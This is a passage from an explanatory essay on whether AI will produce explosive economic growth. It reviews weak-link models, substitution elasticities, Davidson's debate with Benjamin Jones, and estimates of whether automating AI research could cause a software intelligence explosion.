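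These figures are from March. The fast simulation in Jones's May slides shows faster growth, reaching 13% by 2040. The newest version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), came out in November and still has the subtitle *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

Other economists also expect something between the two extremes. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that AI capabilities will keep exploding but that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, at least twice the historical rate. Jones writes in his journal article, also published in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), that growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all weak links. According to the author's note, Anthropic approached Jones about a job after the article had reached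 proofs, and his paid work there was due to start on 30 June 2026.

### The evidence that σ is below 1

Jones and Tonetti base their σ partly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They cite a review in which Gechert and colleagues argue for an average elasticity of 0.3. Young found about 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, a firm can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, or it can give machines tasks that people used to do. The studies capture both responses, but σ measures only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ.

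This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but it leaves a wide range of possible values. Two of the three sources are compatible with a σ of 0.5, at which infinitely productive cognitive work would produce a gain of 50% rather than 19%.

Computers provide a more direct test. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing has become extremely cheap. The share of US private business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, firms should have spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. Jones's explanation is that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

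In this kind of model, computers' share can rise, as it did in the 1990s, while they are taking over new tasks quickly, even if σ is low. The later decline suggests that cheaper computing did not make up for slower expansion into new tasks. We cannot infer from it what would happen if AI began to take over tasks much faster than computers did.

### Could AI break the historical pace?

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Its central argument is that AI became a different kind of technology about a decade ago, when systems began to carry over what they had learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect.

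The disagreement is sharpest over physical and social work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a dementia patient through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, arguing that robots can already learn about as well as humans and mostly need more data, computing power and ordinary hardware engineering.

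In Jones and Tonetti's data, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To bring that down to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, compared with 1.7% historically and about 4% in the computer sector. Bayesian Investor's post relies on METR's time horizons, but those come mostly from software tasks, and the post asserts without support that the trend extends to physical work. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 driverless race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

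Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. This is only partly right. Machines can multiply much faster than people, so removing the human bottleneck would allow much faster growth. But Bayesian Investor predicts that energy will then be a limit, and σ would still determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else.

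In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but doubts that their model can capture AI. New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are largest. This is a good objection, but companies have always had that incentive, so the historical automation rate already reflects some of its effect.

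Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment. Adding these workers to Jones and Tonetti's model would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines cannot. In the model, a machine that can do a task is already a perfect substitute for a worker, and the economy can already build more of them. Adding digital workers therefore means assuming faster automation, which is again what Bayesian Investor and Jones disagree about.

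Coey also challenges the model's numbers more directly by arguing that AI may help people with tasks they continue to do. Jones and Tonetti assume that computers never make workers better at those tasks. If AI made people 3% better each year at the last human tasks, instead of 0.5%, even permanent weak links would allow growth of about 3%.

AI may also make research easier. Jones and Tonetti use a parameter φ to describe how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. They set it at −2, which means that ideas get much harder to find as they accumulate. If AI raised φ to −1, the feedback number in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to eventually explode. Coey does not estimate how far AI will change φ and concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

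### Why harms may come sooner than benefits

Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but they can make damage easier, since breaking one essential link may be enough. Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. The rest of the economy limits how much good it can do, but a malicious user could still use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The CES formula has the same asymmetry. If σ is ½ and software makes up 2% of the economy, an infinite amount of software raises output by 2%. Cutting software to a tenth of its current level lowers output by 15%, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers output by 66%. These figures assume that nobody can repair the software or work around its loss, so the damage from a real attack would depend heavily on how quickly people could recover.

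Jones concludes that society should prepare in the years before the large benefits arrive, and that spending a third of 1% of US GDP, about $100 billion, on AI safety would be easy to justify.

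## Could growth explode despite weak links?

In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, machines take over human tasks at the historical pace. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) instead asked what would happen if AI could replace people in almost any job. He defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate, and concluded that it was plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

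His argument starts from population. For most of history, more output meant more food and therefore more people, some of whom had ideas that raised output again. Growth took thousands of years to rise from about 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. From about 1880, people in rich countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth stopped speeding up. If companies could turn output into AI workers, the old loop would start again.

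The loop is powerful because any number of people can use the same idea. An economy with twice as many workers and machines can duplicate every factory and double its output. If the larger workforce also improves technology, output more than doubles. Davidson accepts that ideas are getting harder to find, but in most of the models he examined, a fast-growing supply of AI researchers more than makes up for this.

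He treats weak links as a partly convincing objection. They explain why past automation did not speed up growth, but firms may find ways to do without a task they cannot automate. Automation could also accelerate. If machines took over half of the human tasks in one year, two thirds of the rest in the next and three quarters of the remainder in the year after, people would be left with 50%, then 17%, then 4% of the original tasks. Growth could keep rising even if machines never did every task. If people permanently kept a fixed set of tasks, growth could still surge until those tasks took up most spending.

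Some work may stay with people because customers want a human carer or priest. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, such work would eventually absorb nearly all spending. Davidson doubts this, because countries would be unlikely to let the share they spend on weapons and resources shrink to almost nothing while their rivals kept spending. This is a good objection for goods that people value for having more than others. For most other goods, people can buy more every year even as the share of spending shrinks, as has happened with food.

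Davidson puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. His main figure, a more than 10% chance that both happen, is the product of the two. His outline of the appendices gives about 30%, which is compatible because 10% is a lower bound. He also sees a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck, such as regulation, mining or slow experiments, would prevent 30% growth, but says he spent very little time on that question.

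Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed the case for explosive growth further in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In their analysis, rapid partial automation can also cause a temporary surge in growth.

### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the model of AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He objected to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again, because ancient growth was so close to zero that the ratio could be almost anything. We do know that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that someone in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds.

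If income grew 30% a year, it would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, which Benjamin Jones rounds up to 1,000. He finds that hard to imagine because automating a task does not always let machines produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster and may make traffic worse. Faster travel requires a new invention, and inventions require experiments. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for somebody to build one.

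Davidson answered that income could rise a long way without new inventions. Some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world income. Bringing everyone to that level in 18 years would require 30% annual growth. Benjamin Jones replied that poor countries already fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and insecure property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would solve these problems. Another difficulty is that much of what rich people buy, such as houses in the best locations and other people's time, is hard to supply to everyone.

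They also disagreed about what would happen if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones expected income per person to rise by only 50%, whereas Davidson expected output to quadruple. The formula in the previous section gives a fourfold increase with Davidson's σ of two thirds, and a 50% gain with a σ of about 0.37. Even a fourfold increase amounts to little more than five years of 30% growth. For growth to continue at that rate, AI would have to take on other tasks. Davidson expected it to do so, perhaps by controlling construction robots or developing treatments that greatly extend life. By the end of the exchange, Benjamin Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible, but still thought sustained growth at that rate very extreme.

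### How fast must automation spread?

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues expressed the dispute as a condition on the speed of automation. Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. In the second, higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive in the formal sense if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

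The elasticity of substitution between tasks, θ, has the same role as σ. With θ at 1, automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough to cross the threshold. Fully automating software research alone only just reaches it. Adding 5% automation in the other sectors leads to infinite output within about six years in the simulation.

These low figures depend heavily on θ being 1, which means that automated tasks keep the same share of costs however cheap they become. If θ is below 1, no fixed level of partial automation is enough for explosive growth. Automation must keep spreading, with the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks falling at least (1−θ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour.

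The table works this out for θ = 0.5, starting with half of all tasks automated and equal amounts of AI and human labour.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Share of tasks that must be automated | Human tasks' share of spending if automation stays at half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.99% |

When AI labour grows a hundredfold, the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks must fall by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. Human tasks then still account for half of spending instead of nearly all of it. The earlier example with nine machines per worker met the condition exactly, because machines grew ninefold and the ratio fell to a third.

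Automation across the whole economy would have to be much faster than it has been to meet this condition if AI labour grows quickly. If AI labour doubled every year relative to human labour, the ratio would have to fall by 29% a year, or by 38% with θ at 0.3. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it has recently fallen by about 2% a year, which is enough only if AI labour grows by no more than about 4% a year.

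### Is AI research being automated fast enough?

AI research is the most likely place for such a break. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more computing power or human researchers, a scenario often called a software intelligence explosion.

For growth to explode, the share of research tasks that only people can do must shrink quickly, or those tasks will become the weak link. AI must also quickly come to do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Otherwise, automating more tasks spreads the same chips over more work. A company whose AI could do every research task would still have a fixed research workforce if neither its chips nor its software improved.

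To estimate the human share, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the variation in the length of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining human work. On these figures, software progress alone shrinks the human share by about 69% a year, and a fall of 28% would be enough. That is 3.45 times the required rate in logarithmic terms, which suit compounding better.

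A sceptic could reasonably put little weight on the exact margin because of two of Tadepalli's assumptions. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, but GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt. He also assumes that real AI research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's tests. If long tasks were as common as his most pessimistic value implies, the margin would drop from 3.45 to about 1.4. If research tasks also could not substitute for one another at all, it would drop to about 0.5, and the tasks left to humans would prevent an explosion.

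The efficiency estimate is closer to the threshold. For progress to accelerate, the work that AI does per unit of compute must grow faster than research staff, and it has grown only 1.07 times as fast. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, so the main weak link in this model is the amount of work AI can do with its chips, rather than the tasks left to people.

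In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) approached the question by asking how much researchers' productivity rises as models improve. They measured model capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

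Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported working four times as fast with AI. If AI gave them no benefit when 3.7 Sonnet came out, their speed has risen 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the feedback was probably too weak to reach the threshold over this period. They also think the feedback is getting stronger, and an average over the whole period could greatly understate the effect of the latest models.

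### Compute as a weak link

If progress depended on experiments that a company lacked the chips to run, automated researchers and better software would not help much. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Tadepalli's model does not include this constraint.

How serious it is depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers:

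- Above 1, enough good researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, perhaps by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones.
- At 1, extra researchers always help, but only in proportion to their share of the research effort.
- Below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits the research effort. Progress can then explode only if it would have done so with a fixed number of human researchers, which is unlikely.

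Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and they measured how much the companies increased their compute per researcher in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

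The same data can give opposite answers depending on whether the elasticity is measured in compute or in experiments. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company uses 100 times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity measured in compute is 2, because a tenfold fall in price goes with a hundredfold rise in use. But suppose the largest models also need 100 times as much compute. An experiment of that size now costs ten times as much as before, and the company still runs the same number per researcher, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

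The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The bottleneck would remain if AI researchers did this only as well as people, but if they kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, the same chips would provide a growing number of useful experiments.

The data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A different constant ratio would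 not change either estimate, but one that changed over time could.

Even an elasticity of 1 might prevent an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a case in which compute accounts for two thirds of the research effort. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the effort by only 26%. This cuts the return to extra researchers to about a third, below the level needed for acceleration.

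Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) is more optimistic. It measures the return to research by how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. After allowing for limited compute, the paper gives a reasonable range of 0.5 to 2, and about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration. On this view, scarce compute weakens the feedback from better AI to faster research but may not stop it.

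Compute could also grow. Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips would sustain acceleration on its own, and about an 80% chance for chip production, where robots would also build the chip factories. These estimates assume that AI has already automated the relevant work and that regulation does not get in the way. Building factories would take longer than rewriting software, so these loops support an eventual acceleration more than a sudden one.

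### Limits on working in parallel

A company with enough chips to run a million AI researchers would still have to find useful work for them all to do at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Today's engineers could not do this in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the project, because they have to test one improvement before they can design the next.

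Standard growth models allow each additional researcher to add less than the one before, but they put no limit on how fast a large enough team can go. Trammell adds a limit that rises as tools improve, for example when a better simulator lets engineers test many changes at once. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the research workforce, an explosion proceeds as in the standard models.
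- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, probably with a large initial jump, because AI researchers can share code and results instantly and don't need years of training. Past data give little evidence about the limit, since human research teams have never grown fast enough to reach it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when additional agents start duplicating work.

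Cunningham and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) for the point that extra compute for running AI becomes less valuable to research if human labour does not keep up. This applies the weak-link argument to the research tasks that people still do.
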